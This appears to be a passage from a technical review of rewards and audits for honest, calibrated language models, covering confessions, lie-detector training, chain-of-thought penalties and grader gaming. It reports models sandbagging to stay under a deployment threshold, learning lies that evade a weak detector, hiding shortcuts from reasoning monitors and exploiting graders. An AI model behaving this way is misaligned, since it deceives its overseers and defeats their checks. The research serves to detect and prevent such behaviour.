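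On one test, however, the model's confessions counted as complete less often after training. The test measured sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, and the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the new failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. This may be because a judge can confirm a wrong answer more easily than a motive. Barak and colleagues regard most of these failures as borderline.

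Most of the other failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't recognize its mistake. A model that believes the lighthouse opened in 1907 will report that its answer was accurate, and the confession will be honest but wrong. Confessions therefore can't replace fact-checking. They also come after any misconduct, so they reveal it but do not prevent it.

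Because the judge doesn't need to be told in advance whether the answer broke a rule, developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks as well as to special honesty tests. Confessions also work when the model writes no reasoning before it answers. However, they have a fixed format, and a model may answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody asked about. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model either the confession or the written reasoning, and the monitor often did worse with the confession. Many of those tests were about whether a hint had influenced the answer. That isn't misconduct, so the model had little reason to confess it.

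Supervised training on small mistakes can have a similar effect. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned models to make occasional factual errors and admit them when asked. This honesty carried over to tasks in which the prompt gave the model a hidden objective and told it to avoid being caught. Under questioning, the trained models revealed the objective so reliably that detection reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The original model lied and scored 0. The objective was easy for the models to find and report because it was written in the prompt. A goal picked up gradually during training could be harder for a model to describe.

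### How much an honest report has to pay

Barak and colleagues compare the expected rewards of two strategies, but training doesn't always reach the strategy with the higher one. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a similar comparison on small models. In one task, the model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns r if a program confirms the failure. If it says "correct", it earns b without any check, so a model that bluffs by calling a buggy function correct always earns b.

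Let p be the probability that the model's evidence passes the check when it reports a bug, r the reward for a confirmed bug, and b the reward for a bluff. Honesty has the higher expected reward when pr is greater than b. For one of the coding models, p was 0.735 before training, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times the reward for a bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov tried this in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and a task where the unchecked reward went to "I don't know". They counted honesty as collapsed if, by the end of a run, the model gave an honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where it could bluff. This happened in no run with pr/b above 1 and in most runs below 1. Some runs just below 1 avoided collapse because the model got better at producing valid evidence before bluffing became prevalent.

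A control experiment supports this explanation. It rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the same average rate as the real check at the start of training, so better evidence did not increase the chance of a reward. In one set of logic puzzles with pr/b at 0.95, all four models trained with the real check recovered and ended 68% to 85% honest, while all four trained with random rewards collapsed. The difference therefore came from whether the check responded to better evidence. Similarly, a judge that accepts or rejects confessions almost at random would give a model little reason to improve them.

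The reward used early in training also affects honesty. At a ratio of 0.92, models trained from the start on a harder set of puzzles fell to between 4% and 15% honesty, and none was more than 47% honest after 160 steps. When the team first trained the same model with a larger reward for honest verdicts and then cut the ratio to 0.92, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. By then the model's evidence passed the check more often, so honest verdicts earned more reward than dishonest ones even at the lower ratio.

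Rewarding honesty too heavily causes a different error. When pr/b was 3, both coding models labeled about half of the correct functions as buggy. A model could similarly confess to faults that its answer doesn't have. OpenAI's judge scores a confession's accuracy as well as its completeness, which should discourage false admissions as long as the judge can recognize them.

In one of the collapsed puzzle settings, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. They had fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, and it could still identify the true answer afterward. The model had stopped giving the honest verdict but still represented the truth in its activations, where a grader might be able to read it.

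### Rewards that read the model's activations

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to supply the reward itself. They trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to reduce hallucinations, or claims that the evidence doesn't support, in long answers. Their prompts came from a set of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. The process has four steps:

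1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is a hallucination.
2. When a claim looks doubtful, the model considers it separately and chooses to keep, retract or correct it. For the lighthouse, it might write that it isn't sure about 1907, or that the date should be 1911.
3. A further probe estimates the probability that this reply properly dealt with the error. There is one such probe for retractions and one for corrections.
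4. The reward is that probability multiplied by a score for legibility and a score for substance, which here means staying on topic. The original Gemma model gives both scores.

Multiplying the scores prevents a high score on one measure from making up for a failure on another. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1, and a clear but off-topic reply gets 1 for legibility, 0 for substance and 0.9 from the probe. The average would be 0.63, but the product is 0.

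The team also had to stop the model from retracting everything, since a good retraction only has to identify the error, without supplying the right fact as a good correction must. They adjusted the rewards during training to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own activations.

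Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from Google, checked claims and replies, using web search to verify facts. The probes learned to predict its verdicts and then supplied the rewards in its place. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini each time.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than in the original model, but this figure describes a whole system. The trained model worked with the monitoring probes, wrote 32 possible replies to each flagged claim, and used the reward probes to choose one. The reduction has three parts:

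| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less in its ordinary answers | 10 |
| Seeing a correction in its answer makes the model more careful in the rest | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions remove errors themselves | 13 |

Only the first part remains when someone uses the trained model without the probes. Monitoring explains much of the rest. The trained model achieved a 31% reduction when its corrections were kept out of the text. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the same monitoring and with corrections placed in its answers.

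The model made about as many checkable claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so its 10-point improvement didn't come from saying less. The trained model's answers won 50.9% of comparisons judged by Gemini, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. On these measures, it did better than most models trained with precision rewards for long answers, although the improvement in the model itself was also smaller.

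In use, the monitoring probes caught 56% of the hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those and retracted 36%, which together make up about a third of all the hallucinations that still appeared in its answers. Gemini also judged the final results, using much the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels. The team checked samples by hand, but consistent errors by Gemini could affect both the reward and the evaluation.

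The probes' labels came from fact-checking, so the reward is for accuracy that the model's activations can help predict, although Prasad and colleagues describe the probes as reading the model's beliefs. If the model firmly believes that the lighthouse opened in 1907, a probe may find no internal sign of doubt.

Reading a model's activations still has an advantage over asking the model. The team sampled 256 replies to each hallucination from the untrained Gemma, then chose among them either with the probes or by the ratings from 1 to 10 that Gemma wrote for its own replies. Choosing with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher, so Gemma's activations contained information about the quality of its replies that its written ratings did not.

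It is unclear how long a frozen copy can protect the reward. The policy trained for only 360 steps, during which correcting errors was apparently easier to learn than exploiting the probes. Prasad and colleagues say more training could change this.

### Training with a lie detector

Prasad and colleagues' reward gave the model nothing extra for making a false claim. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied the harder case in which an undetected lie earns a higher reward than the truth. This can happen when people prefer a pleasing falsehood because they don't realize it is false.

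They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, the prompt tells an app's AI assistant that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply says no. A reply counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts something earlier in the conversation. The prompt therefore gives a grader evidence of what the model knows, which graders usually lack.

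The lie detector was a linear classifier that read activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The team trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. When the detector flagged a reply, a simulated careful labeler reviewed that reply. Otherwise, a simulated careless labeler, who preferred lies, made the choice. Truthful replies were worth 1 point, detected lies −1 and undetected lies 2. The team trained a reward model on the resulting preferences and trained the policy against that reward model.

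The detector's sensitivity is the share of deceptive replies that it catches. If it catches a share s and the model can't tell which lies will get through, the expected reward for lying is

2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s,

which is more than the 1 point for the truth only when s is below one third. At a sensitivity of 57%, an average lie would be worth 0.29, so the truth should win easily. The results were very different.

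| Training method | Detector sensitivity | Replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| Preference training on fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

The model trained with the 57% detector lied in nearly every reply, and the detector missed almost all of these lies. They were no longer typical of the dataset the team had used to measure the detector's sensitivity. Each undetected lie earned the model 2 points, regardless of what share of ordinary lies the detector could catch.

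The 8% figure is approximate because GPT-4o judged which replies were lies, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Its errors could account for much of the 8%, but not for the difference between 8% and 93%.

### Conditions that kept the models honest

GRPO produced mostly honest models when the detector was sensitive, but the share of deceptive replies jumped to more than 85% once sensitivity fell below about 70% to 75%. Cundy and Gleave recommend a sensitivity above 90%.

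Developers can catch more lies by accepting more false alarms. In this experiment, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful replies caught about 68% of lies, and one that wrongly flagged 1% caught about 91%. The second setting sends ten times as many truthful replies to careful labelers, but that is still only 1% of them. A developer trying to save on labeling could easily choose the first setting, which teaches the model to lie.

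The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. When the detector's sensitivity was about 70%, about 90% of replies were undetected lies at penalty weights below 0.05, but stronger penalties brought the rate of lying toward zero. When sensitivity was about 90%, the penalty made much less difference.

The penalty helps only if the reference model is honest. Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest, and Cundy and Gleave then fine-tuned it on the replies that their labels preferred. The penalty can't remove the incentive to lie. An undetected lie is worth 1 point more than the truth, so if the reward model reproduced these rewards exactly, the ideal policy under a penalty weight of 0.1 would multiply the reference model's odds of such a lie by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A penalty this small can keep a model honest only if the reference model almost never writes undetected lies,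 the reward model fails to recognize them, or training stops well before the ideal policy.

The reward model's limitations seemed to reduce lying. Policies generally lied more at the same detector sensitivity when trained with a reward model that predicted the true point values more accurately. With a highly sensitive detector, successful lies were so rare in the labeled data that the ordinary reward model didn't learn to reward them. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which could remove this protection.

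The remaining condition was limited exploration. The preference training in the table used direct preference optimization on a fixed set of pairs, so the model never tested whether a new lie would be rewarded. As the detector became less sensitive and the labels favored more lies, the rate of lying rose gradually, but it stayed below 25% for realistic sensitivities. GRPO keeps sampling new replies, so a few successful lies can quickly become the normal behavior. Training on fixed pairs usually produces a less capable model, but Cundy and Gleave's dataset doesn't measure how useful replies are, so it can't show how large this drawback is.

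The exact thresholds probably won't apply in other settings, because all the results come from one dataset and the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of conversation. Detectors usually become less accurate on unfamiliar material, and a developer may not know by how much. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 follow-up on coding tasks, also found that sufficiently high KL and detector penalties can produce honest policies.

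### When the penalty falls on disclosure

A developer can also make a model less honest by accident. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is useful for monitoring because it often mentions a shortcut before the model takes it. If the grader can see the reasoning and penalizes shortcuts, a model can avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which such a penalty accidentally affected the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If actual shortcuts also increased by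 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause.

Rewards that depend on the reasoning don't always have this effect. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, separate the reward for the final output from any reward for the reasoning text. They call the two rewards "in-conflict" if no text that accurately describes what the model is doing can earn both. This happens when the tests reward cheating and a monitor penalizes any mention of it. A rule that the reasoning must be in capital letters causes no conflict, because the model can still write that it plans to cheat. A reward for sound reasoning steps can help, since better steps also lead to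 better answers.

Researchers trained models on two tasks, inserting hidden flaws into code and keeping track of coin flips. The models' reasoning became much less useful for monitoring when the rewards conflicted, and stayed useful otherwise. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, apparently because current models tend strongly to write down the steps they use. This difficulty may explain why some earlier experiments penalized reasoning without making models hide anything.

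The same test helps explain the design of confessions. The answer and the confession are rewarded separately, so a model that cheated can earn the full reward for its answer and still describe the cheating accurately. If developers lowered the answer's reward after an admission, the two rewards would conflict.

Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally let the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model affect the reward in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second such incident at the company.

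## Testing whether the model improved or learned the grader

A developer can't tell gaming from real improvement by looking only at the reward, because both raise it. An audit has to measure things the reward left out. The simplest audit is to give the starting model and the trained model the same new questions and compare them on several measures, because gaming that improves one measure often makes another worse.

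| Form of gaming | Measurement that exposes it | Warning sign after training |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up on hard questions | Accuracy by question difficulty | Accuracy falls on hard questions but holds up overall |
| Refusing questions the model could answer | Abstention rate by question difficulty | The model abstains on questions the starting model nearly always got right |
| Giving every answer the same hedge or confidence | Brier score split into parts, and AUROC (both explained below) | Calibration error is low, but right and wrong answers have similar confidence |
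| Cutting answers short | Supported claims per answer | Precision rises while supported claims fall |
| Replacing facts with vague statements | Share of unspecific claims | The share rises along with precision |
| Padding with true but irrelevant facts | Relevance, judged against the starting model's answers | Supported claims rise while the win rate falls below 50% |
| Learning the usual confidence for the training questions | Calibration on new subjects | Calibration error is much higher on new subjects |
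| Sounding sure, or exploiting the grader's other mistakes | Scores from a grader not used in training, plus human checks | Most of the improvement disappears |

### Comparing the models question by question

An auditor can group questions by difficulty by sampling several answers to each one from the starting model and counting how many are right. The auditor then needs fresh samples to measure the starting model's accuracy on each group. Some questions will land in the easy group only because of lucky guesses, so if the first samples were reused, accuracy on that group would seem to fall even if training changed nothing. Results for each group can show whether a model gives up on hard questions, as the models trained with a doubled Brier penalty did.

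Overall totals can also hide needless refusals. Suppose the starting model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, while the trained model gets 50 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 30. If the abstentions replaced 20 wrong answers and 10 right ones, the model mostly learned when to decline. But the totals would be the same if it corrected 20 wrong answers and abstained on 30 questions it used to get right, which is half of those it could already answer. Comparing each question's result before and after training shows which of these happened.

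For long answers, the auditor should look at precision, the number of supported claims and the number of unspecific claims together. Suppose biographies average 40 claims before training, 24 of them supported by evidence, and 30 claims afterward, 27 of them supported. Precision has risen from 60% to 90%, and the number of supported claims has also risen. But if 2 of the supported claims were unspecific before training and 12 were afterward, the number of specific, supported claims has fallen from 22 to 15.

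Released models can also lose detail this way. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one part of a coding index, where it was more likely to omit key facts. A test that counts only false statements would not detect these omissions.

### Why a low calibration error is not enough

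A model can bring its calibration error to zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence, as the example of adding "probably" to every answer showed. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the average Brier score into parts that expose this problem.

The method groups answers by stated confidence. For each group, let w be its share of all answers, q the stated confidence and o the share of answers that are right. Let ō be the overall accuracy. Then

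Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- Reliability is the sum of w(q − o)² over the groups. It measures how far confidence is from accuracy, so despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the sum of w(o − ō)². It measures how well the stated confidences separate strong answers from weak ones, so higher is better.
- Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), which is the Brier score of a model that always states its overall accuracy.

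The formula is exact when all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence. In the table below, half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 30% chance.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on everything | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
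| 90% on easy, 30% on hard | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 100% on easy, 60% on hard | 60% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 90% on easy, deliberate errors at 0% on hard | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.248 | 0.045 | 0.95 |

The model that gives 60% confidence on every question and the model that gives 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones both have a calibration error of zero. Their Brier scores, 0.24 and 0.15, differ only because of resolution. The overconfident model, which gives 100% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, has a much higher calibration error than the model that always gives 60%, but it has a better Brier score because its confidence carries some information about which answers are correct.

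An auditor can detect the constant model without the Brier score by sorting the questions by difficulty. The model outputs 60% confidence both on questions it gets right 90% of the time and on questions it gets right 30% of the time, so its calibration error is 0.30 within each group. Its underconfidence in the first group and overconfidence in the second cancel only when the auditor combines the groups.

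AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.50 when confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 when it separates them perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. It therefore shows whether an overconfident model has useful information that a simple rescaling could recover.

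The last row shows why an auditor can't rely on confidence measures alone. A model that deliberately answers every hard question wrong has a calibration error of zero and the best Brier score and AUROC in the table, and only its accuracy shows that it got worse.

Damani and colleagues' results on HotpotQA show how far the measures can diverge. Besides RLCR, they tested two ways of getting a confidence estimate from their correctness-trained model: a linear probe on its activations and the token probability of its answer. The last column gives the Brier score each model would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

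| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.233 |
| Token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.233 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.235 |

The probe's calibration error was fairly low, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and stating 63% every time would have done about as well. Token probability was the best of the three at ranking answers and by far the worst calibrated. RLCR did well at both ranking and calibration, but its Brier score was only about 0.025 better than that of a constant confidence. That improvement is roughly a tenth of the uncertainty term, so RLCR's stated confidence still missed most of what made its answers right or wrong.

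### Calibration on new subjects

A model can score well on familiar questions by learning how often it gets them right. Testing it on new subjects shows whether its confidence depends on the particular question. The most informative subjects are those where the model is much more or less accurate than it was on its training questions, because a model that only learned its usual accuracy will then state the wrong confidence.

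On this test, the linear probe's calibration error rose from 0.10 on HotpotQA to 0.38 on six other datasets. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, found a similar problem with a Brier reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to state its uncertainty about fixed answers to trivia questions, then tested it on grade-school mathematics.

| Method | Calibration error, trivia | AUROC, trivia | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
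|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based reward | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

On mathematics, the model trained with the Brier reward was no better calibrated than the untrained model. It was worse calibrated than the untrained model with reasoning, which is the fairer comparison because the trained model also reasoned before stating its uncertainty. But its AUROC improved, so it had learned something about which answers were likely to be wrong, even though it stated the wrong level of confidence. Calibration error measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an auditor should also report whether average confidence was above or below accuracy.

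Jenane and colleagues' own method did much better. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and used known right and wrong answers to convert that spread into a probability of error. The reward depended on the distance between this probability and the model's stated uncertainty. Plain distance doesn't teach the model to exaggerate here, because the target is a probability rather than a right-or-wrong outcome. The evidence comes from one model and one new subject, so an auditor would want results from several more of each before relying on it.

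A model's confidence may also depend on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six chat models the same multiple-choice answers, presented either as the model's own reply or as a user's suggestion. The models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher for answers presented as their own. The difference was 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and less than 2 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These models had not received the confidence training described earlier, but the same test would be easy to run on a model that had. If its confidence falls when the answer is presented as a user's, some of that confidence did not come from the evidence.

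### Swapping the grader

If training has taught a model to exploit one grader's mistakes, its scores from a different grader should improve less. Suppose the average score rises by 25 points with the training grader and by 10 with a grader not used in training. About 10 points carry over, and the other 15 may reflect the training grader's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues did this kind of check by having three stronger judges review the credits their training grader had newly awarded.

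The auditor should choose a second grader that works differently from the first. Another language model running the same claim-checking procedure will still credit irrelevant facts, as VeriScore does. A grader that compares whole answers or uses other evidence is more likely to detect this padding.

Two graders can agree because they make the same errors, so high agreement doesn't show that either is right. Suppose each gives the correct verdict on 90% of claims. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same claim only 1% of the time, and they will agree on 82% of claims. If they agree on 97% instead, both must be wrong on 8.5% of claims, so most of their errors are shared. A model could exploit those shared errors and appear to improve with both graders. Agreement this close is a reason to check the claims that both accept, especially if the graders come from the same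 developer or were trained on the same preference data.

Adding graders helps only to the extent that their errors differ. A majority vote among three graders with independent 10% error rates is wrong about 2.8% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time.

Independent testers also change graders, though usually not to test for gaming. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grader for several of its checks to a more capable model, chosen for its agreement with human judgment. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. This suggests that the ranking didn't depend much on the old grader. It is weaker evidence about whether models had learned to game a grader, because a composite index dilutes the effect of any one check, and a developer's training grader may share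 the biases of both the old grader and the new one.

### Human spot checks

People can catch errors that graders share, but they need to review outputs from the trained model, because a grader that is accurate on ordinary text may be inaccurate on text written to satisfy it. Cundy and Gleave's weaker lie detector, for example, missed almost all the lies of the model trained against it. Reviewers can check claims on which two graders disagree to find out which grader is wrong. To find shared errors, they also need to check a random sample of the claims that both graders accepted.

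Small samples can reveal large failures but not modest ones. If reviewers check 100 accepted claims and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% with reasonable certainty takes nearly 700 claims from each model. It takes more if many of the claims come from the same answers, because errors within an answer tend to occur together.

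The reviewers may also share the graders' bias. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people accepted more wrong answers after training had made the model more persuasive. Reviewers should have the source documents and enough time to read them, and they shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. Their error rate can be measured by including some claims already known to be true or false.

### How often leading models guess

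Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, runs a public test of guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that its October 2026 revision drops questions that had become too easy, adds new ones, and corrects ambiguous or faulty ones.

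Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It therefore measures how often a model guessed wrong instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the October results for the Gemini and Opus models, and the November article on GPT-6.2 gives Astra's rate. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

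| Model | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | second to Fable 5.2 | 59% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

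The guessing rate means little without accuracy, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Very small models can come close to that rate. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the leaderboard, at 1%. On the current version, the tiny LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%.

A high guessing rate can also make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is, because the rate counts only the questions the model doesn't get right. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on the rest has a guessing rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are wrong. Fable 5.2's guessing rate is about five times Carbon's. But it gets 21 more questions per hundred right and only about 7 more wrong, so it is the better choice unless a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good. Opus 5.5 gets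 about 7 more questions per hundred right than Carbon and 13 more wrong, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

Net score combines accuracy and guessing rate, so models that behave very differently can score almost the same. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports scores on the older version of the test of 42 for Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon was right on 50% of the questions with a guessing rate of 15%, while Astra was right on 63% with a rate of 51%. Argon's accuracy was also 5 points below that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so at least some of its caution may have reduced the number of questions it got right. Net score gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight, which suits some users and not others.

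The rate also depends on the settings and the questions. Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Argon's fell from 15% on the old version to 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. Small differences between models are therefore hard to interpret.

Neither measure would be safe as a training reward without changes. The net score uses the same points as TruthRL's main reward, so it has the same 50% threshold for guessing. The guessing rate has a more obvious loophole, because a partial answer counts in the denominator but not as an error. A model could therefore lower its rate by replacing wrong answers with incomplete ones that the grader marks as partial.

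Artificial Analysis checks whether models have learned the published questions. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. This is good evidence against widespread memorization, but it can't reveal a bias in the grading if the same procedure marks both sets.

### What developers report

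Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The hallucinations chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section, on the model's performance in cases that users flagged. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section with the same title.

Such cases come from real use, so they are more realistic than trivia questions. But users can flag only the errors they notice, so the sample will tend to miss persuasive errors. If the cases come from conversations in which an earlier model failed, a new model will look better partly because some of those failures were due to chance. Running the earlier model again on the same cases would show how large this effect is.

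The GPT-6 Astra card covers honesty separately, under alignment. Its tests for deceptive interactions with users include one on coding and one with a broken search tool. A broken tool makes a good test because the evaluator knows the search returned nothing and can identify a false report without working out what the model believed.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the strengths these models share with Astra and says the company trained them with similar methods. That description doesn't link the improvement to a particular reward. To do that, a developer would need to publish the audit results for two versions of a model trained identically except for the factuality reward.

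## Which properties can be checked in a way that resists gaming

An audit finds gaming only after training, but developers would rather know beforehand which checks a model can learn to exploit. The failures of calibration, factuality and honesty rewards suggest five conditions a check has to meet to resist gaming.

### Five conditions for a check that holds up

The correct answers must be determined independently of the model. Developers who lack an answer key sometimes sample several answers to a question and reward those that match the majority. The model can then raise its reward by giving the same answer more often, even if that answer is wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared this reward with one based on true labels on competition mathematics. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster under majority voting, without a matching rise in accuracy. *When Can LLMs Learn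 to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that long training with rewards derived from a model's own outputs can lead to reward hacking and a collapse in performance.

The behavior the developer wants must also have the highest expected reward. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else fails if the developer wants the model to abstain when unsure, because a guess always has some chance of being right.

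Third, the model must not choose which questions or claims are scored. Even a proper scoring rule can be gamed if the model can pick easier claims. When the reward is correctness plus the Brier score, a claim with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states its confidence accurately. Ten claims about Cape Orrin that are each 60% likely to be right therefore earn an average of 3.6 points in total, while ten truisms about lighthouses earn nearly 10.

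A model can game a reward if it can avoid being checked without giving up points. VeriScore ignores opinions, for example, so a model can raise its precision by replacing doubtful factual claims with opinions. Developers can prevent this kind of gaming without checking every output. The threshold rule for abstention gives "I don't know" 0 points without checking it, so a model that is sure of an answer expects to score more by giving it.

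Finally, behaving well must be easier than fooling the grader. In OpenAI's word-count experiment, the model gamed the task because fooling the weak judge was easier than counting words. But its confessions became accurate, because admitting the error was easier than hiding it. Barak and colleagues expect honesty to have the largest advantage after serious, deliberate misconduct, because the model can then point to the most evidence.

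A developer can check most of this by studying the reward formula and the task. Only experiments can show whether good behavior is easier than fooling the grader, because that depends on the model and grader.

### Nine properties compared

The table applies the conditions to nine properties, each paired with one of the more promising checks. "Partly" means the condition holds in some settings or for some outputs. Several entries are judgment calls.

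| Property and check | Truth is fixed | Good behavior pays most | Model can't choose what counts | No free escape | Easier than fooling the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, marked against a key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated confidence on set questions, correctness plus Brier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abstention on set questions, threshold rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
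| Factual precision, share of claims supported | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Completeness, checklist written before training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Specificity in long answers, bits of information | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Relevance, judge's view of the whole answer | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sincerity, lie detector or confession | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
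| Not misleading the reader, simulated reader answers questions | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Untested |

Short answers and stated confidence meet every condition when the developer sets the questions and the answer key is correct. Abstention nearly meets them all, but the grader needs a clear rule for hedged answers. Without one, a model that answers "possibly 1907" can get credit if the date is right and avoid the penalty if it is wrong.

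Factual precision is much easier to game, although it uses the same kind of facts. A single safe claim earns as much as a full and accurate answer, the model chooses which claims to make, and opinions aren't scored. Completeness is the hardest to game of the properties that apply to long answers, because the developer decides what the answer should contain. However, it misses false claims about anything outside the developer's checklist. Scoring precision as well would catch many of them, but true and irrelevant padding would lower neither score, so the developer also needs to check relevance.

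Developers can measure specificity in bits of information, but they have to decide how much detail is worth the risk of an error. A model writing freely can also raise its specificity score by adding obscure facts that nobody asked for. Relevance can only be checked against someone's opinion of what the user needed. A judge sees the whole answer, so the model can't hide part of it, but tone and length can sway the judge's verdict.

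Sincerity means saying what one believes. A check on sincerity has no fixed truth to compare against, because the belief is part of the model and training can change it along with what the model says. A simulated reader can catch misleading omissions that a claim-by-claim check would miss, but the model isn't penalized for creating a false impression about anything the reader's questions don't cover.

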